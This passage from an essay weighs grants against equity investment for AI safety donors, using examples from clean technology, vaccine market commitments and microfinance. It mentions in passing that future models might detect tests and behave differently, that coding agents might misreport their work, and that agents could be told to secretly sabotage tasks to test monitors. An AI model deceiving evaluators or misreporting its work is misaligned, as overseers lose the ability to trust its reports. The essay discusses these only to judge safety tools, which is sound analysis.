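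- **Catalyze Impact** helps founders set up AI safety organisations.
- **Seldon** finished its last programme in April 2026. Its co-founder Esben Kran is also Juniper's platform partner, according to MATS's *Juniper Ventures*.

Workshop Labs went through Seldon's first programme and later appeared among Juniper's investments. Connections like this help a fund find companies early. They also mean that a donor who asks either Juniper or Seldon for a reference on the other isn't getting an independent opinion.

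In an angel network, members hear about the same startups but decide separately whether to invest. They usually pay no yearly management fee and can turn down any company they think is harmful, though each has to do their own checks or trust another member's. The AI Safety Seed Funding Network is one example. A donor thinking of joining can ask how many deals members have completed in the past year and whether founders found the members useful. If the same startups are also pitching to SAIF and Halcyon, the network may do little except add more investors to the same rounds.

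### Three companies and three screens

A fund's screen is the set of rules it uses to decide which companies to consider. Ralston's essay outlines SAIF's screen, and the two MATS pages list the subjects that interest Juniper and Halcyon. MATS lists these subjects for people who want a mentor, so the funds may apply other rules when they invest. The table shows how three hypothetical companies would do against these criteria.

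| Company | SAIF | Juniper | Halcyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules | Fits | Fits, as a guardrail | Fits if it blocks severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons |
| A seller of coding tasks that AI developers use as training environments | Unclear | Could fit under "data" | Doesn't fit unless the tasks train safer behaviour |
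| An interpretability lab | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Halcyon's list of subjects is the narrowest. It includes reinforcement learning "for safety", so a company that only makes models better at coding would have trouble qualifying. Juniper's list ranges from energy and hardware to insurance and policy. A company that supplies electricity to data centres could arguably qualify, even though Juniper's assurance label sounds stricter than SAIF's definition.

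The training-environment seller is the most important of the three cases, because Hobbhahn considers this business a likely way for a safety company to drift into speeding up AI. None of the three lists rules it out by name. The interpretability lab easily passes all three, yet if it used all of its own detectors to train models, it could weaken the best check on whether those models are deceptive. Screening by subject can't catch this, because the harm depends on how the company uses its method.

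McCormick describes another test that does look at effects. At a retreat, Halcyon asked about 20 leaders in AI and AI security to stand on a grid according to whether they wanted AI to go faster or slower, and whether a few organisations or many should control it. Halcyon tries to back projects that people anywhere on the grid would find valuable. A filter against biological weapons does well on this test, but training environments fail because people who want AI to slow down would object.

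The test can be hard to apply. Halcyon has invested in an unnamed company that plans to build enormous computing clusters secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. Nearly everyone likes the idea of protecting models from theft, but someone who wants slower progress might not want the clusters built at all, unless another company would otherwise have built less secure ones.

A narrow screen can be worth a surprising amount. Suppose a quarter of a broad fund's money goes to companies with a b_i of 1.5, and the rest goes to companies that do nothing for safety. In a narrow fund, 80% goes to the useful companies. With the fees and additionality from before, and assuming both funds are fully additional, the direct good per dollar is:

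- broad: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.09
- narrow: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 1.5 ≈ 0.29

At an r of 0.4, the broad fund would have to return about 50 cents more per dollar to catch up. It might, since it has more companies to choose from, but its investors should then think of it mainly as a way to earn money to give later.

### What to ask a fund

Donors will probably have to get much of the information they need privately. SAIF did not disclose its size or investors at launch, and funds generally have more reason to publicise the companies they backed than the ones they turned down. McCormick gives a better reason for discretion, which is that clever founders will pretend to meet his criteria if he describes them in too much detail. A fund can still show its criteria to someone who is about to invest.

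**Written exclusions.** The fund should state precisely in its legal documents which businesses it won't back and who can make exceptions. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, which several national security investors have signed, commits signatories to avoiding companies that would undermine the defence of free societies, but only "consistent with our fiduciary duties and investment approach". A manager could use that phrase to justify almost any profitable deal. "We will not invest in companies that sell training environments to AI developers" is much harder to get around, although the fund would still need a rule for companies that start selling them after it invests.

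**Rejected deals.** A donor can ask the manager to describe three companies, without naming them, that the manager expected to make money but turned down because of their effect on safety. If a fund has never given up a promising deal for its mission, its safety screen probably isn't changing what it invests in. In the interview, McCormick gave the example of a founder who put him off by claiming every week for six weeks that the round was about to close. That is a sensible reason to walk away, but any investor would have done the same.

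When judging founders for the fund, McCormick looks for people who gave up a lot to do this work, such as a well-paid job. This is fairly easy to check and hard to fake, and it shows that founders care. But people who care a great deal can still build something harmful, so the donor should also ask who assesses the product.

Fund managers normally earn more only when the fund makes more money, but a fund can also tie their pay to impact. If a $20 million fund returned $50 million, the managers' 20% share of the profit would be $6 million. The fund could hold back half of that unless an outside reviewer found that its companies had met safety targets set at the start. A target based on how many outside researchers use a company's tests would be closer to what a donor wants than one based on customer numbers, which would reward the company that sells the most filters.

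If a company changes its aim, a fund with a small stake can't make it keep its research team. The fund can refuse to invest again, vote against the change if it has a vote, or sell its shares if it can find a buyer. The fund's manager may also welcome the change, because the new business might be worth more. The donor can ask what the fund did the last time this happened, and whether it will tell its investors when it happens again.

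**Fees.** The donor should ask for the total in dollars over the fund's life, including legal and administrative costs, because a percentage can obscure how little a very small fund collects. A 2% annual fee on a $2.5 million fund is $50,000, which won't pay for much vetting, so the manager must have another income or be working largely for free.

A donor who invests through a donor-advised fund can keep their own share of the profits for charity, but the mission-focused fund's manager usually takes their share as personal income. Some managers may have pledged to give it away, and the donor can ask to see the pledge. In a combined organisation like Halcyon, the share that goes to the nonprofit matters just as much.

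AI developers sometimes invest in funds as well as companies. Anthropic, for example, backs Menlo Ventures' Anthology Fund, whose interests include trust and safety tools. A fund that owns evaluators should say whether any developer or its senior staff have invested in it, and check whether such an investment would stop the evaluators from doing independent audits.

To show whether the fund has room for the donor's money, the manager should be able to say how much the fund has raised, when it last made an investment, and what it would do with another $100,000.

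When a manager won't answer most of these questions, the safest estimate of the fund's direct good is zero. In the example at the start, that leaves only the returns, worth about 0.46 per dollar, and an index fund would probably do better.

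## What impact investing in climate and global health shows

AI safety funds are too young to have much of a record, so a donor who wants to know how such investments turn out has to look at other fields. Philanthropists have put money into climate technology, global health products and small loans to poor people long enough to see some results.

### The clean technology bust

In 2006, Silicon Valley's venture firms began to invest heavily in clean energy. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) calculates that they put in more than $25 billion by 2011 and lost over half of it. More than 90% of the companies that raised their first large round after 2007 returned less than those early investors had paid.

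The results varied enormously by type of company. The last column of the table is only a loose comparison.

| Type of company | Returned per dollar invested | Closest match in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | About 17 cents | A lab that needs years of research before it has a product |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents | Devices that prove where an AI model is running |
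| Software | About $3.50 | Monitors and testing tools |
| Finance for large projects such as solar farms | 25 cents | None |
| Other, including energy consultants | 20 cents | Audit firms and consultancies |

Companies working on new materials lost the most money. They needed longer than the three to five years that venture firms like to wait, and often had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while they were still developing the technology. Then they had to compete with cheap solar panels or natural gas on tiny margins. Medical startups also take years and a lot of money, but drug companies often buy them before the product is finished, which few energy companies wanted to do with energy startups.

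Most AI safety startups don't need factories, and AI developers and security firms are plausible buyers, as OpenAI's interest in Goodfire showed. The clean technology losses are therefore a poor forecast of M for a company that sells monitoring software. But even the software result depended heavily on one company, Nest, a thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion. If Gaddy and colleagues had counted Nest as an ordinary software company, the return on clean technology companies funded in 2010 would have been −23% a year instead of 45%. A donor who had picked five startups that year would probably have missed Nest.

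The study measured profits but not carbon emissions, so some of the investments that lost money may have done a lot of good. It counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without being sold or raising new funding, so a small firm that was steadily cutting its customers' energy use could count as a failure.

But the losses also hurt companies that came later. Yearly venture investment in the field fell from over $5 billion in 2008 to $2 billion in 2013, and the number of new companies fell from 75 in 2007 to 24 in 2013. If AI safety funds promise high returns and disappoint, investors may refuse to meet founders who start good companies in 2030. Donors who think a project is unlikely to make money should therefore give it a grant rather than help it convince investors that it will be profitable.

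### Breakthrough's patient money

One response to the bust was to find investors who could wait. In December 2016, Bill Gates and nearly two dozen other investors launched Breakthrough Energy Ventures with up to $1 billion (Korosec, 2016, *Bill Gates Is Heading a $1 Billion Clean Energy Venture Fund*). The fund was prepared to wait up to 20 years for a return (Fortune, 2018, *Breakthrough Energy Ventures Invests in Two Energy Storage Startups*).

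Breakthrough Energy's *Investor Update 2026* (2026) reports that the fund has backed more than 130 companies. One of the first, Form Energy, makes long-duration energy storage on an industrial scale. The companies have raised about ten dollars for every dollar Breakthrough put in.

That ratio isn't evidence of additionality, because some of the companies would have raised the later money anyway. Several funders can also count the same dollars. Quidnet Energy, another of Breakthrough's early investments, had already received money from the climate nonprofit Prime Coalition, so both could count whatever Quidnet raised next. Breakthrough promises "venture-scale returns" in the update but doesn't say what the fund has earned so far, so outsiders can't tell whether its patience has produced those returns.

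Other parts of Gates's climate group have shrunk. He dissolved its European unit in March 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Breakthrough Energy*. Its Catalyst fund, which raised more than $1 billion to help build first-of-a-kind plants, has stopped making new investments after supporting ten startups. Bloomberg Law's *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026) notes that President Trump's attacks on climate policy were hurting the market for such companies at the time. A startup that depends on the Illinois audit law faces the same kind of political risk.

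Patience is also worth less to a donor who expects powerful AI soon. If a dollar loses 8.3% of its usefulness each year and 80% of the proceeds reach charity, a dollar returned after 20 years is worth:

0.8 × 0.917^20 ≈ 0.14

An investment would have to return about seven times the amount invested for its financial returns alone to match the best alternative grant. If powerful AI arrives in five years, a company that needs 20 years to succeed will be too late to help, even if its shares eventually become valuable.

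### Prime Coalition's test

Prime Coalition uses charitable money to invest in climate companies that ordinary investors won't fund, or would fund only on harmful terms. Since 2014, it has helped 247 partners put $315 million into 38 companies, according to its *Catalytic Investing*.

It has also done something unusual, which is to check its own judgments about additionality. Prime Coalition's *Additionality in theory and practice* describes the method:

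1. One team checks whether the company could prevent or remove at least half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.
2. A committee of ordinary investors, most of whom fund companies at a slightly later stage, discusses whether the company could raise enough money on suitable terms without Prime. Members explain why they wouldn't invest, or how their terms might harm the mission.
3. Other people judge whether the business could work, so nobody can make up for a weak case on one test with enthusiasm about another.
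4. Prime later checks whether the companies it turned down raised money within six months.

The committee had considered 103 companies when Prime published its results. Prime followed up on 68 that it hadn't funded. The committee had expected 54 of these to struggle, and 83% of them failed to raise money in the six months. It had expected the other 14 to succeed, and 9 did. Prime puts the committee's overall accuracy at 78%.

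That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 50 of the 68 companies failed to raise money. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 74% of the time. The committee still had some predictive skill, since only 17% of the companies it expected to struggle raised money, compared with 64% of those it expected to succeed.

If the same were true of the companies Prime funded, *a* would be roughly 0.8. The true value could easily be lower, because some companies would have found the money in the seventh month, and Prime may have picked the strongest candidates. Still, this is better evidence than most impact investors have.

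A group of AI safety donors could copy the method cheaply by asking four or five venture investors to write down whether each startup will raise its round without charitable money, then checking the answers six months later. Investors in AI move quickly, so the group would have to replace its forecasters or repeat its questions often. Prime also had to adapt its test. When it started, it could usually assume that nobody else would fund a climate startup. According to founder Sarah Kearney in ImpactAlpha's *Deploying catalytic capital to bridge financing gaps for climate action*, that changed after venture investors returned to the field. Prime then also had to consider whether it could offer better terms or let a company choose a product that profit-minded investors would discourage. A monitoring startup in 2026 is more likely to need that second kind of help.

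Prime's first test is much harder to copy. Engineers can estimate how much carbon a heat pump saves and multiply by likely sales. Nobody can do this for a tool that detects deception, because the disaster it might prevent has never happened. An AI safety donor can count how many models a tool has tested or how many hidden faults it found in trials, but estimating from those counts how much the tool lowers the chance of catastrophe takes a judgment that later data may never settle. A donor who borrows Prime's process should therefore trust its estimate of *a* more than any number for *b*.

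Prime's later work offers a model for combining charitable and commercial capital. Azolla Ventures, a fund that passed its $200 million target, uses equal amounts of each. ImpactAlpha reports that Azolla judges whether a company could make money, while Prime judges its likely impact and whether it needs charitable capital. An AI safety fund could likewise let people who don't share in the profits decide which companies qualify. Prime has since begun a pilot to check other managers' funds on behalf of philanthropists.

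### Guaranteeing sales

The Gates Foundation makes grants, and it also invests through its Strategic Investment Fund. One of its methods is a volume guarantee, in which a manufacturer lowers its price and the guarantor promises that buyers will order at least an agreed amount. If they order less, the guarantor pays for the difference.

The foundation and other funders used this for contraceptive implants, small rods under the skin that prevent pregnancy for several years. Health services in poor countries wanted more of them but found them expensive, while the makers didn't know how many they could sell at a lower price. In 2012 and 2013, the funders guaranteed Bayer and Merck six years of sales, and both companies cut their prices by about half.

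A guarantee can be so cheap because the guarantor pays only for guaranteed units that go unsold. Suppose a manufacturer cuts its price from $20 to $10 in return for guaranteed sales of 10 million units. If health services buy 9 million, they save $90 million and the guarantor pays $10 million for the remaining 1 million. If they buy all 10 million, the guarantor pays nothing. But if they want only 4 million, the guarantor owes $60 million for the other 6 million.

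The saving is additional only if the price would have stayed high without the guarantee. A manufacturer might have cut it anyway as sales grew, in which case the guarantee mainly protected the manufacturer's profits. The same doubt applies to the totals in MedAccess's *Impact Case Studies 2025* (2025). MedAccess, which the British government's development investor set up to offer guarantees, reports that 559 million people have benefited from products bought on its guarantee terms and that buyers have saved more than $217 million, or about 39 cents a person. The 559 million includes people who would have got the product at the old price, so the savings are probably a better measure of what MedAccess changed.

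The Gates Foundation still uses volume guarantees, including for new HIV prevention drugs, according to its *Healthcare Delivery*. These guarantees suit products that health agencies buy by the million and factories can make more cheaply in bulk. An evaluator of advanced AI models may have ten customers, each with a different system to test, and its main cost is expert staff. A guarantee of twenty orders might persuade it to hire two more people, but wouldn't halve its price.

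### Insuring investors against losses

By 2010, the Gates Foundation had paid for early research on many drugs and vaccines that were about to need large, expensive trials. It wanted investors to cover some of the cost, so it designed the Global Health Investment Fund with the bank J.P. Morgan. The fund had raised $108 million by the end of 2013.

The foundation and the Swedish aid agency Sida promised to cover the first 20% of any loss and half of the rest. For a $100 million fund, that works out as follows:

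| The fund loses | The guarantors pay | The investors lose |
|---|---|---|
| $10M | $10M | $0 |
| $30M | $25M | $5M |
| $60M | $40M | $20M |
| $100M | $60M | $40M |

Raising the money took about two years even with this protection, according to *GHIF* (Casanova 2017), a case study for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private lending arm. This suggests that many of the investors wouldn't have joined without the protection.

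The guarantors got real control in return for their support. The foundation could veto any investment that didn't serve the fund's charitable aims, and every company had to accept binding terms on what it would charge in poorer countries (Cheney, 2017, *This fund seeks a traditional return and grantlike impact for global health*).

One of the fund's investments, made in 2014, was in EuBiologics, which makes a cholera vaccine. After a hurricane destroyed much of Haiti's water supply and sanitation in October 2016, EuBiologics shipped a million doses, and about 730,000 people had received one within a month of the storm. The fund's managing partner, Curt LaBelle, said that without the investment the company couldn't have finished its manufacturing process and expanded it to millions of doses a year. The investment probably did help, since there was a worldwide shortage. But LaBelle was describing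 his own fund, in which the IFC had invested $10 million.

The fund's other well-documented success was moxidectin, a drug for river blindness, most of whose patients can't pay for treatment. The fund provided $13 million to the nonprofit developing the drug, according to Global Health Investment Fund (2019). US regulators approved it in 2018 and gave the nonprofit a voucher for a faster review of another medicine. The nonprofit sold the voucher to the drug company Novo Nordisk, then used the proceeds to repay investors and continue its work on river blindness.

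The American law that created the vouchers therefore deserves part of the credit for moxidectin. In ImpactAlpha's *Global Health Investment Fund clears a profit with voucher sale*, the nonprofit's founder says the drug would have stayed on the shelf without the vouchers. Investors could profit from a drug for patients who couldn't pay because the law provided a voucher that could be sold. AI safety has no equivalent. A government could create one, such as faster data centre approval for developers that pay for open safety research, but a donor can't invest on the assumption that it will.

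The fund's financial result is less clear. Dimon, J.P. Morgan's chief executive, said it was meant to return 5–7%. At the end of 2016, its investors had made gains comparable to those of the American stock market, but only on paper. The Gates Foundation's *Global Health Investment Fund* lists the foundation's involvement as over and doesn't report a return. The fund's managers later raised $300 million for a successor, Adjuvant Capital, which is some evidence that investors were satisfied.

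Donors could insure an AI safety fund in the same way. On a $20 million fund, they would risk up to $12 million. But SAIF, Juniper and Halcyon already raise money without a guarantee, so offering one might only pay investors to take risks they would have accepted anyway. A guarantee would make more sense for a fund limited to startups that a committee like Prime's expects to struggle to raise money.

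The price terms are easier to copy, since a startup could charge banks for its monitor and give it to researchers for free. But such terms work better in global health, because a vaccine protects a child in a poor country as well as a child in a rich one. A monitor that works for a bank may miss deception in a frontier model, so cheap access to a product built for banks could do little to reduce severe risks.

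### Promising to buy a vaccine

Pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries in the 2000s. Vaccines against the strains common in those countries were in late trials. But manufacturers had little reason to build factories for customers who could pay only low prices, especially since buyers could demand even lower prices once the factories were built.

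In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to solve this with an advance market commitment, a promise to reward companies for supplying a product that meets an agreed standard. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain how it worked:

1. A company signed a ten-year contract to supply a certain number of doses a year for no more than $3.50 each.
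2. It earned a share of the $1.5 billion, based on how much of the expected need of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply.
3. It received its share as an extra payment on its first sales.

GSK and Pfizer each started with a promise of 30 million doses a year, which earned each of them:

(30 ÷ 200) × $1.5 billion = $225 million

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the vaccine. It has reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, though the commitment deserves only part of the credit. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it.

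The paper makes a rough comparison with a rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the same international buyer, was supporting without any such commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, about 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, less than half of the total who did. A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence for that estimate, and *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, calls for more checks on its figures.

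Activists complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. The two companies later accepted $2.90, a difference of $96 million a year on 160 million doses, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have taken less from the start. But they calculate that offering $2 would have been worse if it had carried even a 4% chance of the companies refusing, because each lost dose mattered so much more than the saving. This is a fair reply to critics judging in hindsight, but the same reasoning could justify paying drug companies much more than $3.50. Competition did more to lower the price, but only in 2019, 12 years after the pledge, when the Serum Institute of India qualified, reportedly at $2 a dose.

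For AI safety, the hardest step would be writing the standard that a product must meet. Regulators can test whether a vaccine produces immunity to certain strains. But a company can tune a deception detector to pass whatever trial the funder announces, and a future model, unlike bacteria, may recognise the trial and behave differently.

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design for an advance commitment to buy a product depends on how close the product is to being ready. If it nearly exists, the funder should pay for capacity, which in AI safety might mean trained audit teams available at short notice. If it is still far off, it helps to make users pay part of the price, so that the funder doesn't buy something that meets the specification but that nobody wants. If AI developers won't pay even a tenth of the cost of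 a new safety tool, they probably don't plan to use it.

A promise to buy is also only reliable if the buyer will still have the money. Gavi hoped for $11.9 billion for 2026–2030 but has a budget of $10 billion after the United States withdrew its support, according to GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker*. Even a buyer with dozens of government donors can raise less than it hoped, so a startup should be cautious about hiring staff based on one philanthropist's pledge.

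### Compartamos and its borrowers

Microfinance is the business of making very small loans to poor people. Its biggest controversy came from an investment that made a very large profit, whereas the usual worry in all of the cases above was that investors might lose money.

Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican charity that lent to poor people in rural areas. Grants paid for its early growth. Around 2000 it moved its lending into a company, and investors paid about $6 million for it in total. In April 2007 the owners sold 30% of the shares for $450 million, in an offering that valued the company at $1.53 billion. According to Lewis (2008), the investors had earned roughly 100% a year for eight years. At that rate, an investment grows about 256-fold in eight years.

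Much of this gain went to organisations with a social purpose. Just before the sale, the original charity owned 39.2% of the company, a fund run by the American nonprofit Accion owned 18.1% and the IFC owned 10.6%, about two-thirds in total, according to CGAP (2007), a microfinance body and early donor. CGAP made nothing on the sale because it had given grants rather than buying shares, as Salmon points out. But its grants had helped pay for the charity's stake, which was worth about $600 million at the sale price.

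Supporters argued that the profits had done a lot of good. After becoming a company, Compartamos roughly doubled its growth rate, to 46% a year, and had 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006. Many of them might otherwise have had no loan or a worse one. Accion said the sale had shown the true value of lenders that pursue both profit and a social purpose, and hoped others would follow.

The borrowers had paid for much of that success through interest rates close to 100% a year. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank to free poor people from moneylenders, thought Compartamos had become a moneylender itself. Executives received $150 million from the sale, according to *Social Entrepreneurship Banco Compartamos* (Baron, 2008). The owners were selling shares they already held, so the offering raised no new money for loans.

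The supporters have a good case for the years before the sale, when Compartamos reinvested profits to reach more people, though it could have charged less and grown more slowly. Their case is weaker for the years after. Salmon notes that the new shareholders paid 27 times the bank's annual profit. They would have lost money if the bank had sharply cut its interest rates, so the sale made it harder for Compartamos to pass its success on to borrowers. Whether the charities' gains made up for this depends on what they did with the money, and a donor estimating r faces the same question.

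The comparison with AI safety is imperfect because the borrowers were both the customers and the people the charity meant to help. A safety company is supposed to protect mostly the public, who pay it nothing. If a monitoring startup charges a bank too much, a donor needn't worry about the harm to the bank. But a lenient evaluator could harm the public, and its investors, including charities, would profit from that leniency.

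Such harm would also be much harder to notice. The argument over Compartamos started because anyone could find out what it charged, but outsiders can't see how much risk a lenient test has let through. Coefficient's promise to give its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation reduces its own conflict of interest but doesn't change the evaluator's incentives. Before investing in an evaluator, a donor could ask it to publish how many serious problems it finds each year and how many of them the developer fixes before release.

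## Three decisions worked through

Suppose that in December 2026 a donor hears from a theory group, a company that monitors AI agents, and two researchers who don't yet know whether they have a product. All the inputs are invented. As before, the best alternative grant is worth 1 per dollar, and r is 0.4 unless the donor has a reason to change it.

### A theory group with no customers

Four mathematicians study how AI agents form goals. They want $600,000 to work for two years, and no customer would pay for the results. Even *The case for AGI safety products* says that theory-heavy groups such as MIRI and ARC probably shouldn't be for-profits.

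If a_g is 0.8 and b_g is 1.5, a grant is worth:

0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20

Now suppose the donor insists on shares. The group has to find something to sell, so it builds a tool for checking proofs, and this takes up most of its time. The good done by each additional dollar falls to 0.3, and the donor expects to get back 20 cents per dollar on average:

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32

The fall in b decides this case. If the group could take the investment and carry on as before, the investment would be worth 1.28, slightly more than the grant. But it stops being better once b_i drops below 1.4, which happens if the product reduces the value of the research by more than about 7%.

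A donor who was too hopeful about M could still justify buying the shares. M would have to be 2.4 to match the grant, which would follow from assuming that the tool has a 10% chance of returning 24 times the money. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) cites a study of more than 21,000 venture financings between 2004 and 2013, in which only about 4% returned more than ten times the money, even though venture investors had chosen to back all of the companies. A 10% chance of 24 times isn't believable for a group with no customers.

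Overestimating a does less harm here. If a_g is really 0.5, the grant's direct good falls to 0.75, which is below the alternative. The group may well have other funding options. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive said in July that the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster. But if Coefficient would have paid half and can now spend that money on other safety work worth 0.8 per dollar, the total is 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15, so the grant is still better than the alternative.

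The donor should put more effort into checking b_g. A grantmaker commenting on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* described a quick way to do this by comparing a proposal with several copies of a grant that is barely worth making. Here $600,000 would pay for six alternative grants of $100,000 each. If b_g is 1.5, the theory group should be worth nine such grants. A donor who would rather have seven of them than the theory group doesn't believe b_g is 1.5, and should use a number below 1.17. That would bring the grant down to 0.93 or less before counting any money it frees up elsewhere.

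Asking large funders whether they would pay, and how soon, also helps. The 2026 post *we need unhobbled donors*, which urges individuals to give early, says good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. Funding a project quickly might therefore add several months of work even if a large funder would eventually have paid.

The Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) allow payment in instalments for larger multi-year projects, with each instalment dependent on the grantee completing and reporting on earlier milestones. The donor could pay $300,000 now and the rest a year later. The milestone should be a public account of what the group tried and what failed. If the money depended on proving a particular theorem, the mathematicians would have a reason to choose one they already knew how to prove.

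The donor should review the grant on 1 December 2027, before paying the second half. It would be a bad sign if the donor chose three outside researchers to read the group's work and none could name anything in it worth building on. If a large funder has meanwhile offered to pay for the second year, the donor can use the $300,000 elsewhere.

### A monitoring company with an oversubscribed round

A company sells software that watches AI agents at banks and stops them from doing damage. It wants $10 million and investors have offered $15 million. The donor is considering $200,000, which is worth:

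0.05 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.86

The alternative grant is better. The a_i is low, at 0.05, because investors are putting a lot of money into this kind of company. Straiker, which protects businesses' AI agents, raised $64 million in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*). Zenity raised $125 million in August, with backing from SoftBank, Hitachi and LG (Dina, 2026, *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*). Rein Security raised $25 million in October (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*).

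Returns make up 0.80 of the 0.86, so the decision depends mostly on r. With the other inputs fixed, the investment passes only if r is above 0.47. Donors with different forecasts about AI could reasonably put r above or below that threshold.

| What the donor expects | r | Value of the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: a dollar loses 3% of its usefulness a year and comes back after eight years | 0.63 | 1.32 |
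| The starting assumption: it loses 8.3% a year and comes back after eight years | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Fast progress: it loses 20% a year and comes back after four years | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Very fast progress: it loses half its usefulness every two years and comes back after four | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Fast progress, but a dollar given later buys three times as much useful work | 2.40 | 4.86 |

#### If the donor expects slow progress

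The investment seems to pass easily at 1.32, and some models support waiting. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best plan is to spend nothing on research yet if AGI is very unlikely to arrive this decade. However, Forethought describes a future in which AI research isn't fully automated until around 2045. Safety researchers would then have two more decades to gather resources, but might lack great opportunities to spend them.

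The donor also has to use the same forecast to estimate M. If AI advances slowly, banks will probably have fewer agents to monitor, and the company will sell less. If that cuts M to 1.2, the investment is worth only 0.82.

An index fund is a better comparison for this donor than the alternative grant. At 7% a year, it would multiply the money by about 1.72 in eight years, which is worth 1.08 at an r of 0.63. The company beats that only if M is above 1.62, but the average traditional fund in the earlier comparison of impact funds returned 1.51. A donor who expects slow progress should therefore probably buy the index fund, unless they have good reason to think this company will do better than most.

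#### If the donor expects fast progress

The donor has to estimate how much a dollar could still do by the time an investment returns it. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that money given in 2026 can buy things that money given in 2028 can't, because political opportunities close and new researchers take time to train. The post expresses less confidence about the size of this effect, and the 0.20 in the table is based on a large one.

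Other donors may later give much more to AI safety, which is another reason to use a low r. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's charitable fund, employee pledges and matching gifts were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November 2026. That excludes the founders' pledges, which they can revoke. If 5% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $7.2 billion, almost four times the grants expected for 2026. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and money in donor-advised funds could take much longer to reach charities. So much of this money may arrive after the donor has to decide, but before the monitoring company pays anything back.

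The last row of the table reflects the hope that AI systems will do cheap and useful research for donors who have waited. A donor who believes this should want to save nearly all their money, but the monitoring company would be an odd place to put it. They could instead buy shares in large AI companies and sell them when that research becomes available. Forethought accepts that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, so someone with $200,000 should be reluctant to use an r above 1.

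#### Small errors that would reverse the answer

If the donor believes a founder who says the company really needs them, they might use an a_i of 0.20. The investment would then be worth 1.04 and seem to pass, since it needs an a_i of only 0.17. But a donor can't tell from one conversation whether a $200,000 cheque would leave the company with $10,000 more than it would otherwise have had, or with the roughly $33,000 more needed to pass.

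The answer would reverse only if M rose to 2.35, and even 2 is generous. In the study Levine describes, almost two-thirds of financings failed to return the investors' money. Suppose 65% return nothing, 31% return three times the money, and the other 4% are the big successes. Those successes would have to return an average of 27 times the money for M to reach 2.

A company in a crowded round needs the donor's money less, and investing in it also tends to be expensive. The CFA Institute (2026) points out that the price an investor pays scales every later outcome. If competition raises the price by 25%, M falls from 2 to 1.6 and the investment is worth 0.70.

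#### What to ask the company for

The donor should ask for the names of two investors the company has turned away, and find out how many customers have renewed at full price. They should also look for evidence that the monitor can catch an agent trying to hide something. *The case for AGI safety products* concedes that nobody has yet verified in practice that monitoring makes a good safety product. An outside team could instruct agents to secretly sabotage a task and count how many the monitor catches. If the company can't afford this test, the donor might do more good by funding it with a grant, on the condition that the company publishes the results, than by buying shares.

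If the donor still wants to invest, they should ask for the same price as the lead investor, free use of the monitor for safety researchers, and a yearly report on what the staff work on. But the company has $5 million more than it needs, so it can easily refuse.

The first review should be on the day the round closes, say 31 January 2027. If the lead investor has pulled out, a_i might rise to 0.5. But the investor may have found a problem with the business. If that problem cuts M to 1, the investment is worth 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00, no better than the alternative grant. The donor should find out why the investor left before offering to fill the funding gap.

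A donor who does invest should review the company's work in January 2028, because the investment will probably not have returned any money by then. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* reports that more than half of the venture funds started in 2020 had begun to pay investors back, which means many had paid nothing after about five years. It would be a warning sign if the company had moved its engineers from catching concealed behaviour to comparing how well different agents perform. The donor probably couldn't sell the shares, but could decline to invest in the next round.

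### Two researchers who may have a product

Two researchers have a method for spotting when a coding agent misreports its own work. They want $150,000 to develop it for six months. The donor thinks there is an even chance that businesses will pay for it.

| | If there is a product | If there isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.6 × 1.3 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 1.26 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 0.72 |
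| Grant | 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Convertible grant | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.17 |

If there is no product, a is higher because few other funders would step in. With a SAFE, the researchers spend the six months looking for customers and find none, so b is only 0.2 and the shares are worthless. With a grant, they publish the method and b is 1.2. This difference in b is the deciding factor in the case. A convertible grant gives the donor the better figure in each column.

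A convertible grant is worth 1.08 if there is no chance of a product and 1.26 if a product is certain, so it beats the alternative grant either way. But if the donor could offer only a SAFE, the chance of a product would have to be above 76% for the SAFE to beat the alternative grant.

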